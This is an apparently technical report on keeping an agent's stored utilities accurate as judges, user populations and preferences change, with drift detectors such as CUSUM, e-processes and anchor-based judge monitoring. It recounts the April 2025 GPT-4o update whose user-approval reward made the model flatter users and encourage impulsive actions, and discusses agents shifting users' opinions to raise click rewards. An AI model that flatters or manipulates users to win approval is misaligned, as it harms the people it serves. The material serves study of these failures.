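Suppose a developer's judge grades an agent's answers against a document such as OpenAI's Model Spec. If a revision removes a style rule, that rule's weight in the judge's total should fall to zero. Stored entries whose utility came partly from following the rule would then be overvalued relative to the rest, so the correct ranking of entries would change. How much this matters depends on the revision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions line by line and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

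But rewording a standard can change a model's scores even when the meaning stays the same to a human reader. When Zhang and Yang reworded their grading prompt without changing its meaning, the spread of the new Mistral judge's scores rose from 0.31 to 0.53 points, while the old judge's spread barely changed. So even an editorial revision is a reason to check the judge against an anchor set.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

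On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a changed reward led the model to become noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

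OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that this signal was often useful but that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. This resembles a change of order, since answers that pleased users could rank above answers that were better by the earlier standard.

The checks before release did not stop the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that offline evaluations missed the problem and that some testers found the model slightly "off", but that OpenAI went ahead because users reacted favourably in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users. Those tests relied on much the same kind of user approval that the new reward had encouraged, so they were unlikely to reveal its fault.

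OpenAI had retrained the weights of a model that had no stored utilities, so the case provides no evidence about how quickly such utilities become wrong or recover. OpenAI could also return users to an earlier version of the model, which had never learned from the new signal. If the operator of a memory like MemRL's restored the old evaluator, the utilities learned under the faulty one would remain in the memory. To undo the damage at once, the operator would need a copy of the utilities saved before the change.

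## When the users change

Many deployed agents learn from the people they serve, through ratings, clicks or choices between two answers. If an entry's stored utility falls in such a system, the product may have attracted different people, even if no individual's preferences have changed. The same people may have changed their minds, or the agent's own earlier choices may have changed what people want. All three causes can have the same effect on the stored number, but their remedies differ. Professional and automated graders raise separate problems, which belong under changes in the evaluator.

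### A new mix of users

Suppose an entry contains the instruction to report results in two lines without explanation. It succeeds for 90% of requests from group A, experienced engineers, and 30% of requests from group B, newcomers. While group A sends 80% of the requests, the entry's long-run value is 0.78, by the same weighted average as in the log-file example. If the product opens to a wider public and group A's share falls to 30%, the value should fall to 0.48, even though no user has changed and the entry works as well as before for each of them.

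An agent with one utility per entry may also have a rival entry that succeeds for 60% of requests from either group. The agent first uses the two-line entry for everyone. After the mix changes, that entry's expected value drops below 0.6 within three updates if alpha is 0.3, and the agent switches everyone to the rival. This is the right choice for a single ranking, but group A now gets an entry that works 60% of the time instead of 90%. The old entry's value stays at about 0.58, so the agent keeps using the rival even if group A later returns to 80% of requests.

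An agent that stores a separate utility for each group would give the two-line entry to group A and the rival to group B.

| Share of requests from A and B | Success with one utility per entry | Success with one utility per group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 78% | 84% |
| 30% and 70% | 60% | 69% |

Separate utilities help even before the mix changes, and they need no correction afterwards as long as each group's preferences stay the same.

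Keeping a separate value for each group takes more data than keeping one pooled value. To estimate a success rate p by a plain average with a standard error of 0.05, an agent needs p(1 − p)/0.0025 uses. At the original mix, the pooled value needs 69 uses. Group A's value needs 36 uses with group A, and group B's needs 84 with group B. Since group B sends only a fifth of the requests, it takes about 420 uses overall to get those 84, six times as many as the pooled value needs. With twenty groups of equal size and a success rate of 30% in each, it would take about 1,680. MemRL updates each entry only a few times, so most group values would rest on one reward or none.

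The agent also has to identify which groups of users matter. Lebedeva, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild*, simulated users whose visible label, comparable to a university faculty, covered two hidden types with opposite preferences. Methods that pooled results by label did worse than a method that learned each user from scratch, with an average reward of 0.60 to 0.61 per recommended item against 0.64. The gap was wider for the rarer type in each label, about 0.50 against 0.64. Their own method, which treats group membership as uncertain and revises it as each user responds, averaged 0.67.

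### How much requests differ between users

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied such differences in real requests. They built 192 settings from the English prompts in WildChat, a collection of prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. Each setting pairs training prompts with test prompts from a later period, a different user group or a different region, such as Paris instead of California. The researchers defined user groups by how early people had started using the service and how many prompts they sent per day.

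The researchers fine-tuned three open-weight models on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. They tested each one against a reference model built from the same base model and trained on prompts from the test users' own period, group or region. GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to 100 prompts in each setting.

The study's main result is an "average loss" of 73%, which is the share of comparisons that the reference model won, not a fall in accuracy. Two equally good models would each lose up to half of their comparisons, depending on the number of ties. The loss also differs greatly between the kinds of setting.

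| What differed | Settings | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won | Similarity of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 64 | 44% | 37% | 0.54 |
| User group | 56 | 87% | 2% | 0.61 |
| Region | 72 | 88% | 1% | 0.05 |

The similarity score, MAUVE, compares two collections of text and approaches 1 when they are alike. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96.

Models trained on earlier prompts were only slightly worse than the reference models, partly because the reference models for later periods had also trained on the earlier months and so shared much of the same data. Models trained on other user groups or regions were at an almost total disadvantage. Differences between the prompts do not explain this, because prompts varied less between user groups than between periods. Repetition may explain part of it, since Seegmiller and Preum noticed that high-volume users often sent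 the same template repeatedly, so some reference models had probably trained on near-copies of the test prompts.

GPT-4o judged every comparison, so the grading standard stayed the same and the differences came from what people asked. The study suggests that opening a product to a new group can matter far more than a year of gradual change among its existing users, but it concerns models' weights and does not show how fast a stored utility becomes wrong.

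### Values learned on earlier users

When a new group of users has little data, the agent can begin with values learned from earlier users and update them as the new users' rewards come in. This saves trials if the two populations are alike but wastes them if they differ.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) used simulated students to test whether preferences learned from past users help a system adapt to new ones. Each student arrived once, asked 24 questions and chose between two answers to each, written in different teaching styles. The paper's system, CODuel, models how preferences varied among past students and uses that model as the starting point for each new student. Excess regret is the total amount by which the displayed answers fell short of the student's best option, minus the part that is unavoidable because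 the system must show two different answers. On three sets of new students, CODuel had 23% to 26% less excess regret than a version that learned each student's preferences separately.

The researchers then ran two negative controls, in which earlier users could teach the system little or nothing about later ones. The first numerically simulated users with no shared preferences. The second shuffled the teaching-style labels separately for each student, so a liking for proofs in one student might become a liking for analogies in the next. Without CODuel's safeguard, transfer raised excess regret by 13% for the simulated users and made no clear difference for the students with shuffled labels. With the safeguard, excess regret stayed within 1% of its level without transfer in both controls.

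As a safeguard, CODuel tests whether the population model improves predictions. Before each choice, one learner predicts it using the population model and another predicts it using only the current student's earlier choices. CODuel uses the population model only if at least eight students have finished and the first learner's average advantage over the second, across all those students, exceeds half a standard error.

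That average gives every past student the same weight, so it would react slowly to a new population. If transfer helped the first 300 students and then hurt later ones by the same amount, nearly 300 more students would pass through before the test turned transfer off. Puech and colleagues assume a stationary population and offer no guarantee under preference drift.

Results for new users also depend heavily on how the system summarises past users. Two older methods estimate a population average and start each new user's estimate near it. On new student profiles, they removed 23% of the excess regret of random choice, compared with 30% for learning about each student separately. An average may suit few users if their tastes differ widely.

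Lebedeva and colleagues varied how closely a new cohort matched the old one. Their method converts each old success rate into a fixed number of imaginary observations, kappa. With kappa at 10, an old rate of 0.78 counts as 7.8 successes and 2.2 failures, however many real observations it came from. If the true rate for a new user is 0.48, the expected value after n uses is

(7.8 + 0.48n)/(10 + n)

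which comes within 0.05 of the truth after 50 uses. With kappa at 40, it takes 200. The table shows how much the old cohort's data raised early reward per item, compared with starting from nothing.

| Kappa | Unrelated cohorts | Partly aligned | Fully aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.083 |
| 40 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.098 |

Giving old data more weight helped when the cohorts matched and reduced the benefit when they did not. Even with unrelated cohorts, early reward rose on average, but some users were worse off. Lebedeva and colleagues ranked users by how much expected reward they lost relative to the best possible recommendations. With kappa at 10 and unrelated cohorts, the loss at the 90th percentile was 12.3 successes larger, out of 250 items, than when the method started from scratch. With fully aligned cohorts, it was 19.6 smaller.

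Real cohorts can be very similar. In a campus quiz held in 2024 and 2025 with different players each year, the success rates of player groups on different kinds of question had a correlation of 0.985 between the years. In simulations based on these data, the old values raised average reward only from 0.618 to 0.627. The reward was for a correct answer, and students' knowledge may change more slowly than people's preferences.

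They also ran a field trial with 713 registered players. Correctness improved by 6.2 percentage points more with their system than with random questions, but this result covers only 52 players. In a broader analysis of 96 players, the difference was 3.3 points and not statistically significant. Because the trial compared the system with random questions, it cannot show how much the old cohort's values contributed.

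### When people change their minds

The two-line entry's value could also fall from 0.78 to 0.48 if group A still sent 80% of the requests but the entry's success rate with that group fell from 90% to 52.5%, perhaps because the engineers now wanted explanations. Storing a separate value for each group would not prevent this error, because group A's value would be stale.

Aggregate data often cannot distinguish changes in existing users from the arrival of new ones. In WildChat, later prompts tended to be longer and to contain more formatting instructions. Existing users may have learned to write such prompts, or newcomers may have brought different habits. An operator would have to follow the same people over time to find out.

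#### Giving older preferences less weight

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. The standard method counts all pairs equally, so if people have changed their minds, their old and new choices contradict each other and look like noise. In 2024 a group at University College London and Microsoft Research posted a version for changing preferences. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, call it non-stationary DPO. It multiplies each pair's contribution to the training loss by

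weight = gamma^(T − t − 1)

where t is the time step at which someone expressed the preference and T is the present. Gamma lies between 0 and 1 and here sets how fast old preferences fade. At 0.95, a preference 14 steps older than the newest counts about half as much.

Suppose the data cover 100 steps of equal size and a preference reverses 20 steps before the end. Without weighting, only 20% of the data support the new preference, so the model learns the old one. With gamma at 0.95, the new preference has about 65% of the total weight. If the reversal came only 10 steps before the end, the new preference would have about 40%, and the old one would still dominate.

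Son and colleagues simulated such reversals by labelling early pairs with one reward model and later pairs with another. When most preferences reversed shortly before the end, their method predicted the new preferences up to about 20 percentage points more accurately than standard DPO. When nothing changed, the two methods performed equally well. On one dataset, however, they calculated gamma from the known date of the change, and a deployed system would have to estimate that date.

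The experiments on gradual change used survey answers that moved step by step from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Accuracy was above 60% with weighting and around 55% without. Strictly, this simulates a changing population, since a mixed group of Americans and Germans would give a blend of American and German answers. The weights depend only on a preference's age, so the method treats new users and users who have changed their minds alike.

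#### Forgetting only what has changed

Weighting by age also reduces the influence of old preferences that still hold. For example, a user who used to want short answers and now wants detailed ones probably still wants correct ones.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, propose a more selective method for choosing among several language models' answers. A small neural network predicts how a user will rate each answer. The system also tracks how uncertain it is about different combinations of user and answer features. It chooses the answer with the highest

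predicted rating + c × (recent error for this user) × (uncertainty about this answer)

where c is a constant. The recent error is a running average in which the latest error has a weight of 70%. If predictions for a user have been accurate, the system almost always picks the answer with the highest predicted rating. If they have been poor, it explores more.

PEARL builds on a standard method in which every observation lowers uncertainty and nothing raises it. PEARL raises uncertainty when a prediction error is larger than the recent average for that user. The increase is proportional to the squared error and applies only to features like those of the misjudged answer. If predictions fail for long answers, for example, uncertainty about length rises and PEARL tries alternatives, while uncertainty about formality stays low. This step doesn't change the prediction itself, which is corrected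 by regular retraining on the latest 2,000 observations.

If only 5 of the network's 128 feature directions have changed, a method that raises uncertainty equally everywhere has to add about 25 times (128/5) as much in total as a method that raises it by the same amount in only those 5. This assumes that uncertainty was spread fairly evenly to begin with.

The main test used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. After initial training, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy inverted the ratings of some users, so that their favourite answers became their least favourite. The table gives the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the data.

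| Users inverted | PEARL | PEARL without restored uncertainty | No exploration | No updates | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | – | 0.684 | 0.664 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

A system that never updated did worse than random choice when three quarters of the users were inverted. Restoring uncertainty added 2.5 points when half the users changed, but almost nothing when a quarter did. Methods that kept only a sliding window of recent data scored between 0.544 and 0.560 with half the users inverted, hardly better than chance.

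These results are stronger evidence for limiting forgetting to the users who changed than for limiting it to the tastes that changed. Each affected user's ratings reversed completely, so the test included no one who changed their mind about length but not about accuracy. The case for forgetting only the changed taste rests mainly on the calculation about feature directions.

The ten passes also repeated the same interactions, whereas a deployed agent usually handles each request once. After a single pass, PEARL was 1.3 points behind the system without exploration when a quarter of the users had changed. The two did not differ significantly when half had changed, and PEARL was 4.7 points ahead when three quarters had. For an agent with few interactions per user, the benefit is therefore clear only after a very large shift.

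MemRL could not forget in this way because it stores only one number per entry. It cannot lower confidence in an entry's length without also lowering confidence in the entry's accuracy.

### When the agent changes its users

An agent that recommends articles, explanations or products influences what people see, and people may come to like what they see often. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model this process. A user's opinion and each recommended item have a position between −1 and +1, which could stand for opposition to or support for a proposed law. With the settings in their main experiments, the opinion of a user who clicks on an item becomes

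new opinion = 0.25 × original opinion + 0.2 × current opinion + 0.55 × item's position

If the user does not click, the item has no influence and the user's opinion moves back toward their original one. The reward for a click is 1 minus a tenth of the distance between the user's current opinion and the item.

In this example, a user starts at −1 and always clicks, while the platform keeps recommending an item at +1. The table shows the reward for that item at each stage, and the reward an item at −1 would earn from the same user.

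| Clicks so far | User's opinion | Reward for item at +1 | Reward for item at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Many | 0.375 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

A stored utility for the item at +1 would rise from 0.80 toward 0.94, although the item never changed. The higher value is correct, because the user now likes the item more, but the agent helped cause that change in preference.

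Brief exploration would not reveal this. If the agent tries the item at −1 once after many clicks on the item at +1, it gets a reward of 0.86 and has reason to go back to the item at +1. But that one click moves the user's opinion to about −0.73, so a second try would get a reward of 0.97, more than the item at +1 ever does. MemRL's update rule does not account for such an effect on later rewards. An agent that plans over many steps could account for it, but could also learn to move users toward opinions that are easy to satisfy.

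Mollabagher and Naghizadeh mainly ask whether users can protect themselves by clicking less. A user who halves their clicks each period eventually stops clicking and returns to their original opinion. A user who cuts back only after their opinion has drifted too far can keep using the platform and end each period within a chosen distance of their original opinion.

The model also includes a utility for users, which in the experiments weighs enjoyment and closeness to their original opinion equally. For the user who always clicks, this utility settles at about −0.22, even though the platform receives a reward of 0.94 per recommendation, the highest under any of these habits. Rewards from clicks can therefore rise while users become worse off by their own standard.

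Clicking less also distorts the rewards, because the platform earns nothing from an item that the user skips. If a user skips half the recommendations to limit their influence, an item's average reward falls by about half, just as it might if the user had come to dislike the item.

This is a mathematical model with no data from real users, and the researchers chose its settings for clear illustration. The speed of the change in the table is therefore not evidence of how quickly real people change. The model also assumes that opinions return to their starting point once the influence stops. If real changes last, reducing the influence later will not undo them.

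### Which preferences an agent should serve

After many clicks, the item at +1 scores higher than the item at −1 under the user's present opinion, 0.94 to 0.86, but the item at −1 scores higher under the original opinion, 1.00 to 0.80. Both comparisons are correct, so more accurate values would not determine which item the agent should recommend.

Carroll and colleagues (2024), who study changing and influenceable reward functions, describe several possible goals for an AI system whose users' preferences drift. Son and colleagues compare their method, non-stationary DPO, with two of these goals. One gives priority to preferences from a privileged time, such as the present, and the other serves the user's initial preferences. Non-stationary DPO has features of both. It treats the latest preferences as the most important during training, but the finished model stays fixed, so future users get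 a model that reflects preferences from their past.

The main argument for serving later preferences is that people learn. A student who at first wants quick recipes for solving problems may prefer proofs after learning what proofs are for. An agent that kept acting on the first preference would give the student answers that no longer suit them. Advertising, friends and other software may have shaped the earlier preferences too.

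However, this standard can reward the agent for changing users' opinions. Suppose the agent can offer only the item at +1. As the user's opinion moves toward that item, the agent's score under the current opinion rises from 0.80 to 0.94, even though the service has not improved. The score would stay at 0.80 if it were based on the user's original opinion, so the agent would gain nothing by influencing the user.

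But the original opinion is a poor standard if the change was good. The user utility in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model counts any distance from the starting opinion as a loss, so it would penalise a tutor for a student's progress as much as a platform for manipulation.

Much of the dispute therefore concerns how the change came about, for example through new information or through repetition. A stored utility does not record this, because a higher rating raises it by the same amount either way. Even a full history of someone's preferences may not show which ones the agent should follow. Puech and colleagues point out that the teaching style students prefer need not be the one that best helps them learn. This is true of both earlier and later preferences. Asking users which preferences they want the agent to follow helps only in part, since before the change they lack the experience that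 might justify it, and afterwards the agent may have shaped the preferences behind their answer.

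## Detecting that stored values no longer hold

A stored utility predicts the reward an entry will earn, so each new reward can be checked against it. MemRL already computes the gap between the reward and the stored value, r − Q, each time it updates an entry. If Q is right, these gaps average zero. If the entry's success rate has fallen from 0.9 to 0.3, the first gaps average −0.6. A single gap proves little, because an entry with a correct utility of 0.9 still fails sometimes, and each failure gives a gap of −0.9. A detector has to combine the gaps from several uses.

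MemRL's current value is a poor reference for detecting a shift because each update moves it toward the latest reward. With alpha at 0.3, seven updates almost close a gap of 0.6. This removes the evidence of the shift, even though the same shift may have made many rarely used entries wrong. A detector needs a fixed reference, such as a copy of last month's utilities.

### Adding up the gaps

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control in factories. To detect a fall in rewards, it keeps a running total U:

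U_new = max(0, U_old + reference − r − K)

The detector raises an alarm when U exceeds a threshold H. It subtracts an allowance K from U at every step so that ordinary noise does not build up. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) explains that K is usually half the smallest shift the operator wants to detect quickly, and that H usually depends on how often the operator can tolerate a false alarm.

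For an entry with a reference value of 0.9 and a possible fall to 0.3, K is 0.3. Each failure adds 0.6 to the total and each success subtracts 0.4, but the total never goes below zero. In this example, the success rate falls after the sixth use.

| Use | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
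| U | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The failure at use 3 raises the total, but the next two successes bring it back to zero. The alarm comes at use 10 with H at 1 and at use 12 with H at 1.5. A higher threshold delays the alarm slightly and makes false alarms much rarer, as the averages for this detector show.

| Threshold H | Average uses until a false alarm, at a success rate of 0.9 | Average uses until detection, after a fall to 0.3 |
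|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 3.4 |
| 1.5 | 805 | 5.3 |
| 2 | about 6,000 | 7.3 |

Small shifts take much longer to detect. If the success rate falls only to 0.8, the detector with H at 1.5 needs about 100 uses on average.

Machine-learning papers usually call this method the Page-Hinkley test. Franck and colleagues show that the two are mathematically equivalent when the reference is fixed. Many versions of Page-Hinkley, including the one in *NOMAD* (2025), use the average of all observations so far as the reference. Each new reward then shifts the reference toward itself, as it does with MemRL's own values, though more slowly when the history is long.

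Most entries in MemRL have only a few uses, too few for each to have its own detector. The gaps from many entries can be combined, but a failure is stronger evidence of change for an entry with a utility of 0.8 than for one with 0.3. To account for this, Franck and colleagues compare two hypotheses for every outcome, one that the predicted probability is right and the other that the true odds differ from the predicted odds by a set factor, such as one half. They keep a running sum of the log of the likelihood ratio, again with a floor at zero. When the alternative is that the odds have halved, a failure adds 0.51 to the sum if the predicted probability was 0.8 and only 0.16 if it was 0.3.

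In their simulations with one outcome at a time, this method raised a false alarm after 234 outcomes on average. It detected a doubling of the odds after 37 outcomes and a halving after 38. It needs only predictions and outcomes, so it would suit an agent whose base model the operator cannot inspect.

The method assumes that the predictions start out correct, so MemRL's utilities could not be used unchanged. A new MemRL entry starts at 0, which as a probability means certain failure, yet attempts that use even the lowest-utility entries sometimes succeed. Several entries also share each reward. Before monitoring began, an operator would have to combine their utilities into one prediction per attempt and adjust those predictions to match past results.

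### Testing after every reward

An operator could also run an ordinary significance test on recent rewards each time a new one arrives, but repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the operator runs it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. Twenty independent tests would raise at least one false alarm 64% of the time.

Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, described this problem in online experiments, where companies compare two versions of a page and check the results continuously. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) measured it in 10,000 simulated comparisons of two identical versions. When an ordinary test was repeated at regular intervals, the share of comparisons that wrongly showed a difference approached 100% as testing continued.

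An e-process avoids this by treating the test as a series of bets. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against a hypothesis at the odds it implies. If the hypothesis is true, no betting strategy is expected to make money, so a large fortune is evidence against it.

By Ville's inequality, if the hypothesis is true, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches c is at most 1/c. An operator who raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often they check the wealth.

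A gambler can bet against the hypothesis that an entry still succeeds at least 90% of the time. If they suspect the rate has fallen to 30%, their bet multiplies their wealth by 0.7/0.1 = 7 after each failure and by 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 after each success. The bet is fair at a success rate of 0.9, because the average multiplier is 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 1. On the rewards from use 7 onward in the CUSUM example, the gambler's wealth goes from 1 to 7, 2.3, 16 and 114, passing 20 at the fourth reward.

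That gambler began betting exactly when the change happened. A gambler who had made the same bets for 100 uses before the change would have lost almost everything by then, and would typically need about 80 uses after it to reach 20, instead of about three. So an e-process can control false alarms and still be very slow to detect a change. Betting less while there is no sign of change reduces the loss.

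*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves the problem by starting a new e-process at every step and combining them. In one version, whenever the gambler's wealth falls below 1, it goes back up to 1 before the next bet, much as CUSUM's total never goes below zero. The guarantee is now that the average time until a false alarm is at least c, though a detector that runs forever will eventually raise one. With c at 100, the version that resets wealth to 1 also raises its alarm at use 10 in the example.

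### Whether the agent or the judge has changed

An alarm shows that rewards no longer match predictions, but not why. The agent may be doing worse work, or the evaluator may be grading the same work differently. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell these apart when the evaluator is a language model.

Li's system runs two sets of e-processes. The main monitor has a separate e-process for each combination of topic and grading criterion, which tests whether the product's average score has dropped more than 0.05 below its level before monitoring began. A cheap judge scores every item, a stronger and more expensive judge scores a random 30%, and the monitor uses the stronger judge's scores to correct the cheap judge's.

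The anchor monitor checks only the strong judge. It uses an anchor set of 200 human-labelled items. After every five ordinary items, the judge scores one randomly chosen anchor again, and the system calculates

gap = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

which always lies between 0 and 1. It compares this gap with the judge's average gap at the start, so a judge that has always been more generous than the human graders causes no alarm. For each criterion, one e-process bets that the judge has become stricter and another that it has become more lenient. In the stricter case, each new gap multiplies the wealth by

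1 + lambda × (starting average − new gap)

where lambda, the size of the bet, depends only on earlier gaps. With five criteria there are ten such e-processes, and the alarm comes when any of them reaches 100. By Ville's inequality, the chance that an unchanged judge ever sets off the alarm is at most 10%.

A change in the product cannot affect the anchors, because they are fixed. But a change in the judge can set off both monitors, since a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores. The main monitor may even raise its alarm first. Li therefore gives the anchor monitor extra time to raise its own, a guard window of W items.

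| Alarms | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither monitor | None |
| Anchor monitor, at most W items after any main alarm | Judge |
| Main monitor, with no anchor alarm within W items | System |

#### Results on two real judge changes

Li tested the method on 1,498 chatbot responses from the HelpSteer2 dataset and 1,498 summaries from the TL;DR dataset. Each run was a stream of 1,200 items, and the change came after item 300. In one condition, the strong judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. In another, the model stayed the same but received a stricter grading prompt. The table shows how often the verdict was "judge".

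| Judge change | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| New version | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, W = 50 | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt, W = 150 | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt, W = 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The method never attributed the score changes caused by the new judge version to the product, partly because the main monitor detects only falling scores and the new version, which is more lenient, raises them. The stricter prompt is a harder test because it lowers scores. With the widest window, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 10 of the 120 HelpSteer2 runs.

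In half of the runs with the stricter prompt, the product had also become worse. Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict in these runs, because a changed judge makes the main monitor's alarm unreliable. After a "judge" verdict, a team therefore needs to deal with the judge first, but the product may also have become worse. When only the product became worse, the method detected it in 41 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs and 56 of 60 TL;DR runs.

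The method depends on checking the anchors often enough. With 50 anchors and one check every 20 items, the main monitor usually raised its alarm long before the anchor monitor. As a result, in a test with a simulated stricter judge, the system wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs. This never happened with 200 anchors and one check every five items, a configuration that cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item.

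Li also ran two older methods on the same stream of anchor scores. One was a z-test, an ordinary significance test, repeated on a rolling window after every observation, which Li describes as standard industry practice. The other was Page-Hinkley, with a threshold set on 60 separate streams in which nothing changed. These are the HelpSteer2 results.

| Method | False alarms in unchanged streams | Detected new version | Detected stricter prompt |
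|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| Rolling z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Page-Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% |

The z-test raised a false alarm before the judge had changed in 16 of 60 runs, which makes it unsuitable for this purpose. The e-process detected the change in 58 of 60 runs (97%), although the verdict was right in all 60 runs with the new version. In the other two runs, the alarm probably came before the change and happened to give the right verdict.

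Page-Hinkley's low score does not show that the method is generally weak. Shin and colleagues note that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay if the distributions before and after the change are both known. In Li's test, the change was small and its size was unknown.

For an agent like MemRL, the anchors could be saved attempts with human grades. If rewards fell while the anchor scores stayed the same, the operator could look for a change in the tasks, environment, users or base model, though the anchors would not show which. The warning might still come too late to keep the stored values on one scale, because the median delay for the new version was 498 items on HelpSteer2. By then, an entry that the agent uses on one task in 50 would have been used about ten times, and with alpha at 0.3 its stored value would reflect nearly all of the change.

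### What anchors cannot show

An anchor set can reveal a change only on the kinds of item it contains. If a new judge grades only database migrations differently and the set has none, the anchor scores stay the same. Even if the set includes some, Li's anchor monitor averages over topics, which weakens the signal. If the judge becomes 0.3 stricter on a tenth of the anchors, the average moves by only 0.03. The number of observations needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the shift, so detection would take about 100 times as long as for a shift of 0.3 on every anchor.

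The monitor can also miss a judge whose ranking changes while its average score barely moves, as happened with the newer Gemma judge in Zhang and Yang's study. Li's e-processes test the average gap for each criterion, so shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. Comparing how the two judges order the anchors, as Zhang and Yang do, would reveal such a change.

Human labels can also become outdated. If a team adopts a new standard and updates the judge to match, the anchor monitor may raise an alarm even though the judge is now right and the labels are wrong. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically.

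### Faults that averages hide

Averages cause a similar problem for the main monitor. Suppose an agent handles six equally common topics and its scores on one of them fall by 0.3. The overall average falls by 0.05, exactly the drop that Li's monitor tolerates, so the change may not trigger an alarm.

Li tested this with a fault that affected only the helpfulness of creative-writing responses. The cheap judge did not detect the fault, so catching it depended on the items the strong judge scored. The table shows results for a mild version of the fault.

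| Items scored by the strong judge | Missed with all topics pooled | Missed with separate topics | Median delay with separate topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 98% | 789 items |
| 20% | 100% | 50% | about 660 items |
| 30% | 100% | 28% | about 585 items |
| 100% | – | 2% | 327 items |

Pooled monitoring never found the mild fault at any of the three sampling rates. With a severe fault and 30% of items scored, pooled monitoring missed 58% of cases, compared with 5% for separate monitoring.

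Monitoring more entries separately requires a higher alarm threshold for each to keep the total number of false alarms down. Wealth in an e-process grows exponentially after a change, so even a much higher threshold delays detection by relatively few uses. In the example of a fall from 0.9 to 0.3, monitoring a single entry with a 10% chance of a false alarm requires a wealth of 10, which typically takes about two uses after the change. Keeping the same overall chance across 10,000 entries requires a wealth of 100,000 for each, which takes about 11 uses. Most entries never get that many. Grouping entries by topic or by the tool they rely on would provide more data, as long as the groups match what changes.

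### Late and missing feedback

Detection also takes longer if rewards arrive late. If a customer-support agent uses an entry 20 times a day and learns a week later whether the problem came back, it will use the entry 140 times after a change before the first relevant reward arrives. A detector that needs five rewards will have them a few hours later, so one that needs fewer would save only those few hours.

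Feedback can be misleading if customers are more likely to rate some results than others. Suppose an entry succeeds 90% of the time, and customers rate 10% of the successes and 40% of the failures. The observed success rate is then 69%. If the true rate falls to 60%, but more dissatisfied customers leave without rating and only 7% of failures are rated, the observed rate is still about 68%. To detect the drop, the operator would have to check a random sample of all attempts, both rated and unrated.

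### Changes that leave no trace

Every detector described so far relies on rewards from the options the agent chooses, so none would detect that an unused entry has improved. Page-Hinkley failed after the second FrozenLake change for this reason.

Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, study this problem in simulated robots and other machines. A robot may have a weakened joint that its current task doesn't use but its next task may depend on. They call such a change dormant if everything the robot observes under its current policy is exactly as probable as it would be without the change. The observations then contain no information about the change, so waiting longer or using a better statistical test cannot help detect it.

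Only a deliberate test can reveal a dormant change. The paper's method uses a set of short test movements, each exercising a particular part of the machine. It compares the machine's response with two predictions, one for a healthy part and one for a faulty part, and updates the probability that each part has failed. It then chooses the test expected to most reduce the risk for future tasks, relative to the resources it uses.

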